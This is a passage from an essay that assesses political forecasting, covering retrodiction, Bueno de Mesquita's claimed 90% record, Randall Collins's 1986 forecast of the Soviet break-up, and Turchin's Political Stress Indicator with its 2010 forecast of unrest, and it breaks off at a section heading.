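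Peter Turchin, like Douglas, has argued that scientific prediction doesn't have to be about the future. For slow processes, retrodiction may be the only practical way to get enough cases. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) describes waves of instability that last two to three centuries, so observing three full waves from now on would take at least 600 years. Many have already occurred, and researchers have applied the theory to societies from ancient empires to nineteenth-century Europe.

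The main worry is still that known outcomes may have shaped the theory, which Miller points out is hard to rule out. A related danger is overfitting, where adjusting a model to match chance patterns in past data makes it worse at predicting new data.

Turchin's own work shows how hard it is to separate predicting an event from explaining it afterwards. Besides the long waves, he finds a cycle of about 50 years in American political violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. There should have been another peak around 1820, but there wasn't. Turchin and Korotayev suggest that favourable social conditions suppressed it. That may be correct, and it fits the theory, but they already knew the peak was missing when they suggested it. To count in the theory's favour, their explanation would have to predict which peaks are missing in countries that nobody has checked.

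Theorists can reduce the problem by recording their retrodictions before they look at the evidence. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to historians, who already make guesses about missing evidence without calling them predictions. For example, at least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Archives in both countries later showed that the debts kept causing friction for decades.

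Britain's National Archives keep many government documents closed for twenty years. A historian can publish a prediction of what they contain, state how confident they are in it, and check it when the documents open. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill and colleagues also propose tournaments in which the organisers have seen recently released documents and the contestants have not. A research project with the same name plans to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and government debt, because so few testable retrodictions exist.

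This works best for facts that nobody knows yet. Historians already know that France had a revolution in 1789, so they can't test a theory by predicting it. But they could predict how wages moved in a little-studied province before a rebellion, then check the account books. They would also have to do this for provinces that stayed calm. Otherwise they might find that wages fell before every rebellion and miss that wages fell just as often where nobody rebelled.

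Northcott doubts that we can learn much about other cases even from successful retrodictions, because a factor that decides one election may not matter in the next. Northcott therefore recommends either predicting the future or studying single cases closely, as historians do, and expects both methods to favour explanations that apply to only a few cases. This seems too pessimistic about slow processes, since a pattern that appears in Rome, Ming China and Stuart England has already held in very different settings. But it may not hold in the next one, so although retrodiction can show that a theory was true of the past, we need predictions made in advance to show that it still holds.

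### The 90% record

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has probably made more forecasts from a formal political theory than anyone else. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who modelled revolutionary vanguards, is a different person.) For his bargaining models, experts list the people or groups with a stake in a decision and estimate each one's influence, position on a scale from 0 to 100, and salience, meaning how much it cares. A crude forecast is the average position, weighted by influence times salience. Suppose the army has an influence of 60, a salience of 50 and a position of 20, while the clergy have 40, 90 and 80. The weights are 3,000 and 3,600, so the forecast is about 53, slightly closer to the clergy's position because they care more, even though the army has more influence. Bueno de Mesquita's models also calculate how the players will bargain and who will give way to whom.

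Reports about him nearly always mention that he is right 90% of the time. The figure comes partly from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst. According to a Hoover Institution article, Feder said the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the events and found it 90% accurate. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* mentions a second evaluation, by academics, with a similar result.

The model's 90% accuracy rate is less impressive than it appears. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) explains that the experts who supplied the CIA's data also pointed in the right direction 90% of the time. But the model was more precise. It was exactly right in about 60% of cases, and the experts were exactly right only half as often. Feder found that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model turned out to be right. This comparison is much better evidence for the model than the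 90% figure, because the experts had the same information.

However, outsiders can't check it, because the CIA has released some of the questions but not the dates on which it asked them. One was who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini, which was much harder to answer in 1984 than on the day after his death in June 1989. But Bueno de Mesquita had published an answer in 1984, naming Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, and in 1989 they became supreme leader and president. Ray and Russett mention in their notes another forecast that readers can date. Bueno de Mesquita's article with Chae-Han Kim on Northeast Asia appeared after the United Nations had voted on admitting the two Koreas, but the editor stated that the journal had accepted it before the vote.

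Such cases show that the model has had real successes, but not how often it fails. *The New Nostradamus* puts the number of his accurate predictions at more than 2,000, while he refers to hundreds in academic publications. Most of his forecasts came from a consulting firm he founded with two colleagues, and many were for private clients. In Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the speaker who introduced him listed successes such as the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, but no failures. Selective publicity can make a record look better than it is, even if nobody is dishonest. Someone who answers 200 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets about 100 right, and if 90 of those successes and 10 of the failures become public, the public record is 90% correct.

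In *Reading tarot on K Street*, a review of Bueno de Mesquita's 2009 book, Philip Tetlock called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive but objected that a 90% success rate is no achievement if the questions are as easy as whether it will rain in Phoenix. The rate is also worthless if the forecaster raises too many false alarms. Tetlock added that beating individual experts is not very hard, since the average of several experts usually does so too.

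Bueno de Mesquita responded by testing his latest model against a forecast of "no change". He entered data from 1980 on about 100 countries and let the model project how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. The table gives the average error in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Period | Bargaining model | "No change since 1980" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
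| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

Predicting "no change" was twice as accurate as the model in the first decade, but less accurate after that. The model used data from 1980, but Bueno de Mesquita designed this version almost thirty years later, when he knew that dozens of countries had become more democratic, so this was not a forecast. He also reports only 8 errors in the model's 98 predictions of whether a country's regime would change. Since 72 of the regimes did change at some point in those 28 years, always predicting change would have produced 26 errors.

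Bueno de Mesquita also tested his model on 162 European Union decisions. The political scientist Christopher Achen had found that the simple weighted average did about as well as more complicated models. Over all 162 decisions, Bueno de Mesquita's model had an average error of 22.8 points and the weighted average 22.5. On the nine decisions for which he had complete data, the model did better, with an average error of 8.9 points compared with 11.8. He argues that 125 of the decisions were a poor test, because the EU already had a policy to fall back on and its members were used to cooperating. It is reasonable to exclude such decisions from a theory of hard bargaining, but he set that limit for this test when the outcomes were already known. It would be more convincing if he had announced it beforehand and then tested the model on new decisions.

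In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) credits a prediction about revolution in Egypt to selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. He says the prediction didn't depend on deep knowledge of Egypt. To confirm this, a reader would need the original inputs and calculations, and a list of the other countries that looked equally close to revolution in 2010.

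His 2009 book provides a better test because it contains forecasts published before the events. Among them was a forecast that the Copenhagen climate summit that December would fail, which he says went against the prevailing view when he wrote it. The summit ended without a binding treaty. In the paperback edition, he graded this forecast and those about Pakistan, and invited readers to do the same.

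## Did any theory predict the Soviet collapse?

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, two years after the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Randall Collins, the sociologist who answered Kuran in 1995, says he predicted the break-up. In 1978, he published a general theory of why states gain and lose territory. He applied it to the Soviet Union in lectures in 1980 and then in a book chapter, *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986). Because the chapter was published before the break-up, readers can check what he claimed.

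### Collins's five principles

Collins measures a state's power by the territory it controls. That depends on whether it can bring more troops to any point inside its borders than a rival can. He used historical atlases to study how borders had moved over about 3,000 years, and arrived at five principles:

1. States with more people and larger economies expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. Total output matters, not income per head, and each conquest adds to the winner's resources.
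2. States at the edge of a settled region, which Collins calls marchlands, expand more easily because they have fewer enemies on their borders.
3. States in the middle of a region face enemies on several sides and tend to fragment. Medieval Germany and Italy did so, and stayed divided until the nineteenth century.
4. As big states absorb small ones, two giants end up facing each other. Either one wins and builds a huge empire, or both exhaust themselves and new powers grow up around them.
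5. A state that expands too far from home overextends itself. Moving and supplying its troops uses up most of its resources, and it starts to lose distant wars, even to weaker enemies.

Collins hasn't always divided the theory up this way. The philosopher Krzysztof Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, summarises the 1986 version without the showdown between giants. In his summary, the fourth principle is that states at the edge absorb those in the middle or turn them into buffers.

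Overextension can bring down a government as well as cost it territory. Collins (2010), in *Geopolitical Conditions of Internationalism, Human Rights, and World Law*, explains that states have historically spent most of their money on their armies, so military strain empties the treasury. Officials and property owners then fight over who should pay, while defeats make the rulers look weak. Popular anger can lead to a successful revolution only once the state's ability to use force is in crisis. An empire that grew over centuries can therefore collapse in a few years.

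### What he wrote about the Soviet Union

Collins treated Muscovy, the tsars' empire and the Soviet Union as one continuous state, whose rise fitted the first two principles. In the early fourteenth century, Moscow was a small, fairly densely populated principality near the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement. It had fewer neighbours than rivals that bordered Lithuania, Poland or the Teutonic Knights. Between about 1390 and 1520 it absorbed the other Russian lands, and from the sixteenth century the emptiness of Siberia protected it to the east.

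Collins argued that the Soviet Union had since lost both advantages. It now faced NATO in the west, the United States across the Bering Strait and a hostile China in the south, so it had become a state in the middle. According to Brzechczyn, Collins counted 478 million people in the Soviet Union and its allies in the 1970s, compared with 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. The Soviet bloc produced $1,027 billion a year and NATO $3,815 billion. If NATO spent 5% of its output on defence, the Soviet bloc would have had to spend almost 19% of its own to match it.

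China, a Soviet ally in the 1950s, makes a large difference to this comparison. If it had remained an ally, the Soviet side would have had almost three times as many people as NATO. Collins's principles don't predict which side China would take.

Collins concluded that Russia would break up into smaller countries in the long run. The break-up would begin only after a military defeat or a political crisis, but would then accelerate. He expected it to follow the borders of the Soviet republics, such as Ukraine and Georgia. The republics had little real autonomy at the time, because Moscow controlled the army, the currency, economic planning and the Communist Party. But they had their own governments on paper and preserved national identities, so they could become real states if the central government weakened, as they did in 1991.

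He didn't think a popular revolution would start the process. In his view, surveillance and indoctrination were working, and strong separatist movements would emerge only after the central government had begun to fail.

### When was it supposed to happen?

The 1986 chapter is much less precise about timing. Collins wrote that geopolitical patterns typically take effect over "a minimum of fifty years through several centuries". According to Brzechczyn, he expected the fragmentation of the Russian empire to last through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. Most of it happened in 1991, before that period began.

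Later accounts make the forecast sound more definite. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, describes it as a prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse within 30 to 50 years. Collins may have said something like this in his 1980 lectures, but readers can check only the published chapter. On his blog, Sociological Eye (2020), he writes that each round of big states absorbing small ones takes 30 to 50 years. Ten years earlier, he had estimated that it takes several centuries for a few large states to emerge.

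In 1995, Collins claimed that a sociologist with a sound theory and the right data can forecast a state's breakdown to within a few decades, though not the final days in which power changes hands. His own chapter had been less precise than that.

Other sociologists argued about this on an email list that October. Edward Tiryakian suggested that anyone who checked what Collins had written before 1990 might question how much of a prediction it was. Stephen Sanderson replied that Collins had predicted the collapse but may have been lucky. Both have a point, since Collins clearly predicted the break-up but not that it would happen soon.

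Collins's lectures were poorly received. Brzechczyn reports that liberals who favoured disarmament accused him of talking like an American chief of staff. Russian dissidents wouldn't accept that the Soviet Union was weak, because that belief might make Americans less determined to oppose it. Hall (1998), in *On collapse of USSR*, says the Sovietologists (specialists on the Soviet Union) thought Collins was "nuts". These reactions suggest that his forecast was not simply conventional wisdom.

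### Did it collapse for the reason he gave?

Collins thinks his theory predicted the collapse. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 while keeping forces in Eastern Europe and north-east Asia and competing in the nuclear arms race. The war drained resources and discredited the government. When Mikhail Gorbachev tried to cut these commitments, he gave up Eastern Europe, and the revolts there eventually led to the break-up of the Soviet Union.

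The war in Afghanistan was a serious failure for the Soviet Union, but it did not destroy the Soviet army. Soviet troops withdrew in good order in February 1989, and the government they left in Kabul outlived the Soviet Union by four months. Collins's condition is still met, because he wrote "a military defeat or a political crisis". But a political crisis precedes nearly every break-up of a state, so the condition would have been met whatever caused the collapse.

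Trubitsyn (2018), in *Macrohistory*, objects that the economy was stagnating and the army decaying before the obvious failures abroad. If so, domestic decline may have caused the foreign retreat, not the other way round. Collins could answer that the burden of the arms race came long before any defeat. Settling this would require an estimate of how fast the Soviet economy would have grown with a much smaller army, since central planning might have failed anyway.

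Tsirel thinks Collins identified an important cause but not the main one. Marxist doctrine required the socialist countries to win the economic contest with capitalism, and they were visibly losing it. That would explain why falling behind the West was so dangerous for the Soviet Union, even though many other governments survive being poorer than their rivals.

Collins also expected military exhaustion to leave the government without enough force to keep control at home. But in 1991 the Soviet army still had more than three million soldiers. In August, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to save the union, but the commanders didn't storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The state had enough troops to take the building, but its leaders and officers were unwilling to use them. Financial and military strain may have contributed to that reluctance, but Collins's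 principles alone don't predict it.

### Others who expected a collapse

Many people expected the Soviet Union to fall before Collins did. doc.surf's *Predictions of the collapse of the Soviet Union* quotes a 1936 passage in which the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky considered what would happen if a "bourgeois party" overthrew the Soviet rulers. He thought it would find plenty of willing helpers among the officials, factory directors and party secretaries. He also wrote that if the officials stayed in power, they would want to own property, because they couldn't leave their jobs to their children. Many Soviet officials did become businessmen in the 1990s. But these predictions were conditional, and Trotsky hoped that the workers would overthrow the officials and keep socialism.

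In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1969), the dissident Andrei Amalrik expected a war with China between 1975 and 1980 to cause the Soviet Union's collapse. In The New York Review of Books, Theodore Draper credits him with foreseeing German reunification and the rise of nationalism among non-Russians, but calls him a "dubious prophet" because the war never happened. The collapse came in 1991, only seven years after the date in Amalrik's title, so a reader judging only by dates might rate him above Collins.

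In *La chute finale* (1976), Emmanuel Todd noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising, which was almost unheard of in an industrial country. He took it as a sign of decay that the official economic statistics concealed, and expected the system to collapse within ten to thirty years, between 1986 and 2006. This was a far better estimate than the one in Collins's chapter. However, rising infant mortality was a symptom of a failing system and doesn't explain why the country split into fifteen states.

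Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, a historian of Russia, argued in *L'Empire éclaté* (1978) that nationalism would threaten the Soviet Union. She stressed the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia. She was right that nationalities would matter, but the Baltic republics led the push for independence, and Central Asia was the region most reluctant to leave. In a referendum in March 1991, more than 90% of voters in each Central Asian republic supported keeping a reformed union.

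The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak had a theory almost opposite to Collins's. By Brzechczyn's account, Nowak argued in 1979 that Soviet-type societies had a single ruling class that controlled the police, the factories and the media. In his theory, people tolerate a little state control and revolt under more, but under a great deal they are too isolated from one another to resist. Nowak thought change came mainly from a series of revolts that citizens lost but that still forced the rulers to make concessions. In 1980, the year the independent trade union Solidarity emerged in Poland, he used this theory to predict the end of socialism.

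Collins expected breakdown to start at the top, under pressure from abroad, while Nowak expected it to start with resistance from below. The Soviet collapse alone can't show which theory is better. Nowak's seems to fit Poland better, since Solidarity survived martial law and negotiated the 1989 elections. Collins's fits Moscow better, because reform there came before large protests.

We also have to count the forecasts that failed. In 1965 Michel Garder predicted that the Soviet government would fall around 1970. According to doc.surf, his book was dismissed as one of a long line of such predictions. People had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, so some predictions were bound to come close by chance.

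### Why most specialists missed it

*Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence 1994) blames the failure to predict the collapse on observers' politics more than on the limits of social science. Conservatives and many on the left expected the Soviet system to last, but for different reasons. Conservatives thought it was evil but too good at repression to be overthrown from within. Many on the left saw it as a flawed version of their own project and expected it to improve.

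Lipset and Bence expected specialists to give an account of Soviet conditions in the 1980s that left room for a collapse. Instead, most specialists effectively predicted that there wouldn't be one. Lipset and Bence don't blame them for failing to predict what Gorbachev or Yeltsin would do, because rulers' decisions depend on accident and folly. Following the sociologist Daniel Bell, they distinguish these decisions from slow processes, such as a decline in economic growth, which sociologists can forecast fairly well.

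In 1988, the political scientist Jerry Hough called it "wildly optimistic" to think the Soviet system would shatter within five to ten years. Two years later, he was sure that Gorbachev would stay in power until at least 1995. Hough was badly wrong, but unlike Collins, he gave dates by which his predictions could be tested. *Back in the U.S.S.R* quotes a 1979 bet by the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz that states such as the Soviet Union were more likely to be around in a hundred years than big companies such as Ford and IBM.

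The demographer Murray Feshbach showed from Soviet sources that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. Yet by the 1970s the conventional view, shared by the CIA, was that Soviet output was about 60% of America's. Scholars also assumed that industry, cities and education would weaken ethnic loyalties, so they underestimated nationalism in the republics. But in a 1969 collection edited by Zbigniew Brzezinski, six of the fourteen articles treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one.

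*The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, argues that the CIA predicted the collapse. The agency's analysts warned in April 1991 that the Soviet system was breaking down and that hardliners might try to seize power, as they did in August. But several republics had already declared independence by April, so the warning was a good assessment of an existing crisis rather than a prediction that one would come.

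The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that international relations scholars had tried to copy the natural sciences but had forecast no better than scholars using older methods. According to Kitchen's summary in *Understanding the End of the Cold War* (2010), Gaddis thought they wanted determinate laws just as natural scientists were coming to accept unpredictability. Kitchen also reports that Ted Hopf thought the way the profession worked had kept scholars from asking the right questions, while Michael Cox blamed the failure to predict the collapse more on poor information than on poor theory.

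Collins's case counts somewhat against Cox, because Collins based his forecast on ordinary totals for population, output and soldiers. It supports Hopf, since most of Collins's audience had the same figures and still dismissed the question. Gaddis is right that the best-known theories failed, but Hall reports that Collins thought a rival, world-systems theory, should have succeeded. It treats socialist states as part of a single capitalist world economy, which is a reason to expect them to return to capitalism. Collins thought many of the theory's supporters were too sympathetic to the left to draw that conclusion.

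### The 1995 exchange

Kuran predicted further surprises in a symposium that the *American Journal of Sociology* published in May 1995. In the same symposium, Collins offered his Soviet forecast as proof that prediction is possible, and Charles Tilly took what Tiryakian saw as a middle position.

Kuran and Collins were partly explaining different things. In History News Network's *Why revolutions succeed or fail (what sociologists say)*, Collins contrasts revolutions in which a growing crowd makes a government lose its nerve with those in which the state has been breaking down for years. In an example of the first kind, a Paris crowd drove out the king in three days in February 1848, but by June the army was crushing a workers' revolt, and within a few years France had an emperor. Kuran's theory explains why such a crowd appears without warning, while Collins's is about whether the state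 was already failing, which outsiders can observe more easily than private opinions.

Tilly looked for recurring mechanisms instead of laws. According to Beck's *Revolutions*, he thought general theories of revolution were doomed to fail. He had earlier compared revolutions to traffic jams. Drivers brake, merge and change lanes for well-understood reasons, but there is no single law of traffic jams because they can have different causes, such as an accident or a public holiday.

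If Tilly is right, the Soviet Union fell because of a particular combination of conditions that each occur elsewhere, such as an expensive army, a stagnant economy and a ruler unwilling to use force. A forecaster might recognise such a combination in time. But the success of Collins's forecast would then be a poor reason to trust his principles in the next case, where the combination will be different.

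Commenting on the three papers, Alejandro Portes observed that sociologists had explained past revolutions persuasively but had been much worse at anticipating new ones. He cited Trotsky's account of Vienna in 1848, where the people drove out the troops but no organised group was ready to take power. The breakdown of a state does not determine who will replace it. This makes Collins's remarks about the republics more impressive, because he had noticed that fifteen governments would already be in place to take over if Moscow's authority failed.

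The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued in 1993 that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–1991. He looks for a state that is losing its effectiveness, an elite that has turned against it and a population ready to protest, and he found signs of all three in the Soviet bloc. For instance, growth had slowed and many educated people could no longer advance. This supports the view that the Soviet Union was at high risk. But Goldstone made the argument after the collapse, and someone would still have to check whether the same signs were absent in countries that stayed stable.

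### How good was Collins's forecast?

Collins's forecast met basic requirements that few forecasts of revolution meet. It was on record before the Soviet collapse, and it named the country and the outcome. It also followed from principles he had published two years before the lectures, and a reader could have reached the same general conclusion from his figures.

Collins's prediction of the Soviet break-up is a weak test of his theory because he gave no probability and allowed such a long period. Suppose a large empire has a 0.5% chance of breaking up in any year. Its chance of breaking up between 1986 and the end of the twenty-second century is then about 66%. Even if Collins's theory had made the break-up certain, it would have been only one and a half times as likely under the theory as under the base rate. If he had committed himself to fifty years, the base rate would have given only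 22%, and his success would have been about four and a half times as likely under the theory. His prediction that the country would split along the borders of the republics adds a little more evidence, but almost anyone who expected a break-up would have chosen those borders, since the Soviet constitution already gave the republics a formal right to secede.

The Soviet collapse is also only one case. Collins thinks the United States was overextended in Vietnam, but the United States didn't break up. According to Hall, Collins attributes this to the much stronger American economy. That is plausible, but his principles don't specify how strong a state's economy must be for the state to survive a given degree of overextension. Someone applying them to every large state in 1980 would have needed such a threshold to avoid false alarms.

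The forecast is also unfinished, because Collins expected Russia to go on fragmenting for two centuries. Since 1991, Russia has fought two wars to keep Chechnya, annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine. On Collins's principles, a long war against a neighbour with richer allies should increase the risk of a further break-up. He could provide a much better test of his theory than the 1986 chapter by stating how likely such a break-up is by 2050.

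## Can slow pressures inside a society forecast unrest?

Structural-demographic theory traces state breakdown to pressures that build up at home over decades, whereas Collins traced it mainly to military strain abroad. These pressures are wages that lag behind the economy, a weakening state, and too many people competing for positions in the elite, the small part of a population that holds most of the wealth and power. Goldstone set out the theory in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*. Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who turned to history, revised its mathematics and in 2010 used it to forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe.

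### From population growth to revolution

Revolutions tend to come in clusters. Revolts broke out from England to China in the mid-seventeenth century and on both sides of the Atlantic in the late eighteenth, with few in between. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls looking, as a graduate student, for something that could strain so many states at once. In 1978 he took a job teaching on a course about American family demography, where he learned how the baby boom had crowded universities and the job market while the government ran larger deficits. He had already noticed the same strains, on a larger scale, in countries heading for revolution.

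Goldstone then collected population figures and found that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. In Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China, it hardly grew from about 1450 to 1550 or from 1660 to 1760, when there were no major revolts.

He argues that when the number of workers grows faster than the number of jobs, wages fall and rents rise. People without land or work move to the cities, where they can organise more easily. Landowners and employers profit from cheap labour, so more families become rich enough to seek high office, but the number of offices doesn't keep up. Meanwhile, the government has a larger army to pay for, and both rich and poor resist higher taxes. In late imperial China, for example, the population quadrupled while the number of elite positions stagnated and the state's finances worsened,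 according to *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023).

Population growth alone would be a poor predictor. England's population almost tripled between 1750 and 1850 without a revolution. The theory therefore depends on how growth affects wages, elites and public finances, and these effects can differ from one economy to another.

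Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected his proposal. By his account, the sociologist Theda Skocpol told him that people aren't passive animals who rebel under population pressure, that the data were probably too poor, that he lacked the training, and that nobody would care even if he succeeded. Historians soon published much better population data, which weakened the second objection. The first is more serious, because people whose low wages may give them a reason to revolt may still stay at home, as Kuran's work suggests.

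### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone combined the three pressures in a single index. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, gives the version behind his American forecast:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Ψ is the Political Stress Indicator. MMP stands for mass mobilisation potential, EMP for elite mobilisation potential and SFD for state fiscal distress.

The mass component is

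MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A₂₀₋₂₉.

Here w is the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head. If GDP per head doubles and wages rise by only 50%, w falls by 25%, even though workers are better off than before. N_urb/N is the share of the population living in cities, and A₂₀₋₂₉ is the share aged 20 to 29, an age group Turchin considers especially open to radical ideas.

The elite component is

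EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s).

The elite's share of the population is e, and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant, so e/s measures competition for posts. The average elite income divided by GDP per head is ε. Turchin assumes that the elite divides whatever output is left after wages, which gives

ε = (1 − λw)/e,

where λ is the proportion of the population that works, roughly half.

The state component is

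SFD = (Y/G) × D,

where Y/G is public debt divided by GDP and D is the proportion of people who distrust the government.

One more equation describes how elite numbers change:

de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w.

When the relative wage is below w₀, employers keep more of what workers produce, and more people get rich enough to join the elite. When it is above w₀, the elite shrinks. The parameter μ₀ sets how fast the elite grows or shrinks.

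Suppose the relative wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the elite's share of the population rises by half, debt rises from 50% to 75% of GDP, and distrust rises from 50% to 70%. Half the population works, and nothing else changes. If we set the elite's original share to 1, ε falls from (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 to (1 − 0.4)/1.5 = 0.4.

| Component | Before | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMP: 1/w | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
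| EMP: e/ε | 2.00 | 3.75 | 1.875 times |
| SFD: debt × distrust | 0.25 | 0.525 | 2.1 times |

Multiplying the three increases gives 4.9, so the index rises about fivefold.

Low wages raise the index mostly by enlarging the elite. If the wage fell to 0.8 and nothing else changed, workers' distress would rise by a quarter, but the index would rise by only 4% because the elite would have more income to share and so less reason to fight. With Turchin's values for twentieth-century America (μ₀ = 0.1 and w₀ = 1), a relative wage of 0.8 adds 0.025 to e each year, so the elite grows by half in 20 years. That growth multiplies the index by 1.5², or 2.25, because a larger elite means both more candidates for each post and less income for each member.

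Multiplying the components is a strong assumption, because a state with no debt then scores zero, however miserable its people are. Romania's government finished paying off its foreign debt in spring 1989, partly by making Romanians go without food and heating, and fell that December.

Turchin treats the index as a warning sign of violence, but his model has no formula for turning it into a probability. A fivefold rise in the index therefore doesn't mean a revolution is five times as likely.

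### What the index showed for America

Turchin could measure most of the inputs directly. The relative wage rose from 1930 to 1960, slipped until the late 1970s and then plunged. Debt began to grow much faster than GDP around 1980, for the first time in peacetime. Polls on distrust of the government go back only to 1958, so the index starts that year. The index began to climb after 1980 and rose very fast after 2000.

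He had no direct count of the elite, so he calculated it from wages, which implied that its share of the population had roughly tripled since 1980. As a check, he looked at wealthy households. The share worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars rose from 2.9% in 1983 to 6.3% in 2007, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29% to 1.26%. His estimate falls between these two rates of growth, although house prices were near a peak in 2007. He also notes that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54% between 2000 and 2010, but his own table shows growth of only 12% up to 2008, followed by a jump in 2010 and a decline in 2012. That looks more like one unusual election than a steady increase in the number of ambitious people.

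Turchin also applied the model to the decades before the American Civil War. The index stayed low until about 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s. In that version he held the state component constant, because there was no fiscal crisis, and gave μ₀ a value fifty times smaller. He made these adjustments, which may be sensible, knowing that war broke out in 1861.

### The forecast in Nature

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin says he began collecting American data around 2006 because someone at every talk he gave on historical cycles asked where America was in its cycle. In early 2010, *Nature* asked several scientists to forecast the next decade. Turchin wrote in a short letter that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe. Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, quotes Turchin's reasons for America: stagnant or falling real wages,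 a widening gap between rich and poor, too many young people with advanced degrees, and exploding public debt.

The forecast was published before the decade it covered, and it named the places and the period. But it gave no probability beyond the word "likely", and it didn't define instability. Turchin says he already had a complete model, but he published the details only in 2013, so readers in 2010 couldn't check whether the forecast followed from it. He had no model of any western European country.

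Part of the reasoning in the 2013 article can be checked. Turchin expected demand for labour to stagnate until 2020, partly because he believed the world was in the declining phase of a long economic wave. He also expected more young people to enter the labour market and real wages to keep falling unless politicians intervened, for instance by sharply raising the minimum wage. The federal minimum wage stayed the same, yet American unemployment fell to about 3.5% by late 2019 and typical real wages rose. The forecast of instability may have come true, but not entirely for the reasons he gave.

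### Did instability grow?

Turchin and Korotayev judged the forecast in 2020, using the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts political events in more than 200 countries. They chose two measures:

- anti-government demonstrations, meaning peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people
- riots, meaning violent demonstrations or clashes of more than 100 people

In the United States, demonstrations and riots both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Demonstrations were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. Britain, France, Italy and Spain followed a similar pattern. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because its reunification complicates the comparison. Their data ended in 2018, so the results don't depend on the pandemic or on the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

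The forecast did better than extending the existing trend would have. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extending that trend would have wrongly predicted further decline. Turchin and Korotayev contrast their forecast with the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argued that violence was declining. Pinker's argument covered all kinds of violence, including murder and war, so the two views only partly overlap. Still, few people in 2010 were publicly forecasting a decade of unrest in rich democracies.

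Turchin and Korotayev picked their measures after the decade was nearly over. They had a good reason for their choice, because revolutions and purges are too rare in these countries to show a trend. But they could have counted only violent events, as Turchin had done for *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012). His database of 1,590 events included riots, lynchings and terrorist attacks but left out peaceful protest. Riots also rose, so the forecast would have passed with either measure. The rise in demonstrations is weak evidence that America was moving towards state breakdown, though, because a large peaceful demonstration may be a sign that people still expect the government to listen.

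The archive's count of American riots shows trends similar to those in Turchin's database, but that database ends in 2010, just before the increase being measured. If the archive's compilers became better at finding protests as more news moved online, unrest would seem to rise everywhere at once. This seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase, but a second count covering the 2010s would show how much of it was real.

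The size of the increase also doesn't strengthen the evidence for the theory, because Turchin hadn't predicted a size. A rise of 20% would have counted as a success too, and a rise was fairly likely when the starting level was so low. Suppose we initially give the theory a 10% chance of being right. If a rise was 90% likely with the theory right and 50% likely with it wrong, then seeing a rise increases that chance only to 17%.

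### Why did five countries change together?

Turchin and Korotayev say that countries differ enough to need separate models. Earlier waves of unrest support this, since America's peaked in the late 1960s and Britain's in the early 1980s. But after 2010 all five countries followed paths that Turchin and Korotayev call "remarkably similar". Slow domestic pressures are unlikely to reach a breaking point in five countries at about the same time unless a shared cause contributes.

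The unrest may have had several causes shared across countries. The 2008 financial crisis led to unemployment and spending cuts across Europe, smartphones made protests easier to organise, and television showed crowds in Cairo bringing down a president. *A Universal Model of Global Civil Unrest* (Braha, 2012) reproduces the yearly distribution of unrest with a model in which stress builds slowly and protest then spreads between places linked by social and communication networks. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that their index leaves out such influences, including food prices and revolutions in similar countries, and that modern countries are too closely connected to be independent cases.

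They could reply that the pressures themselves were shared. Ortmans, Mazzeo, Meshcherina and Korotayev (2017) found in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* that Britain and America had developed similar conditions over the same decades. That is plausible, and a worldwide shock may do more damage where pressure is already high. But the British study appeared seven years after the forecast, so most of the rise it explains had already happened.

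Comparing countries would be a better test. Turchin could calculate the index for thirty democracies today, publish the ranking, and check a decade later whether unrest had grown more in the top ten than in the bottom ten. A shock that hit all thirty couldn't explain that difference by itself.

### The rival forecast from the 50-year cycle

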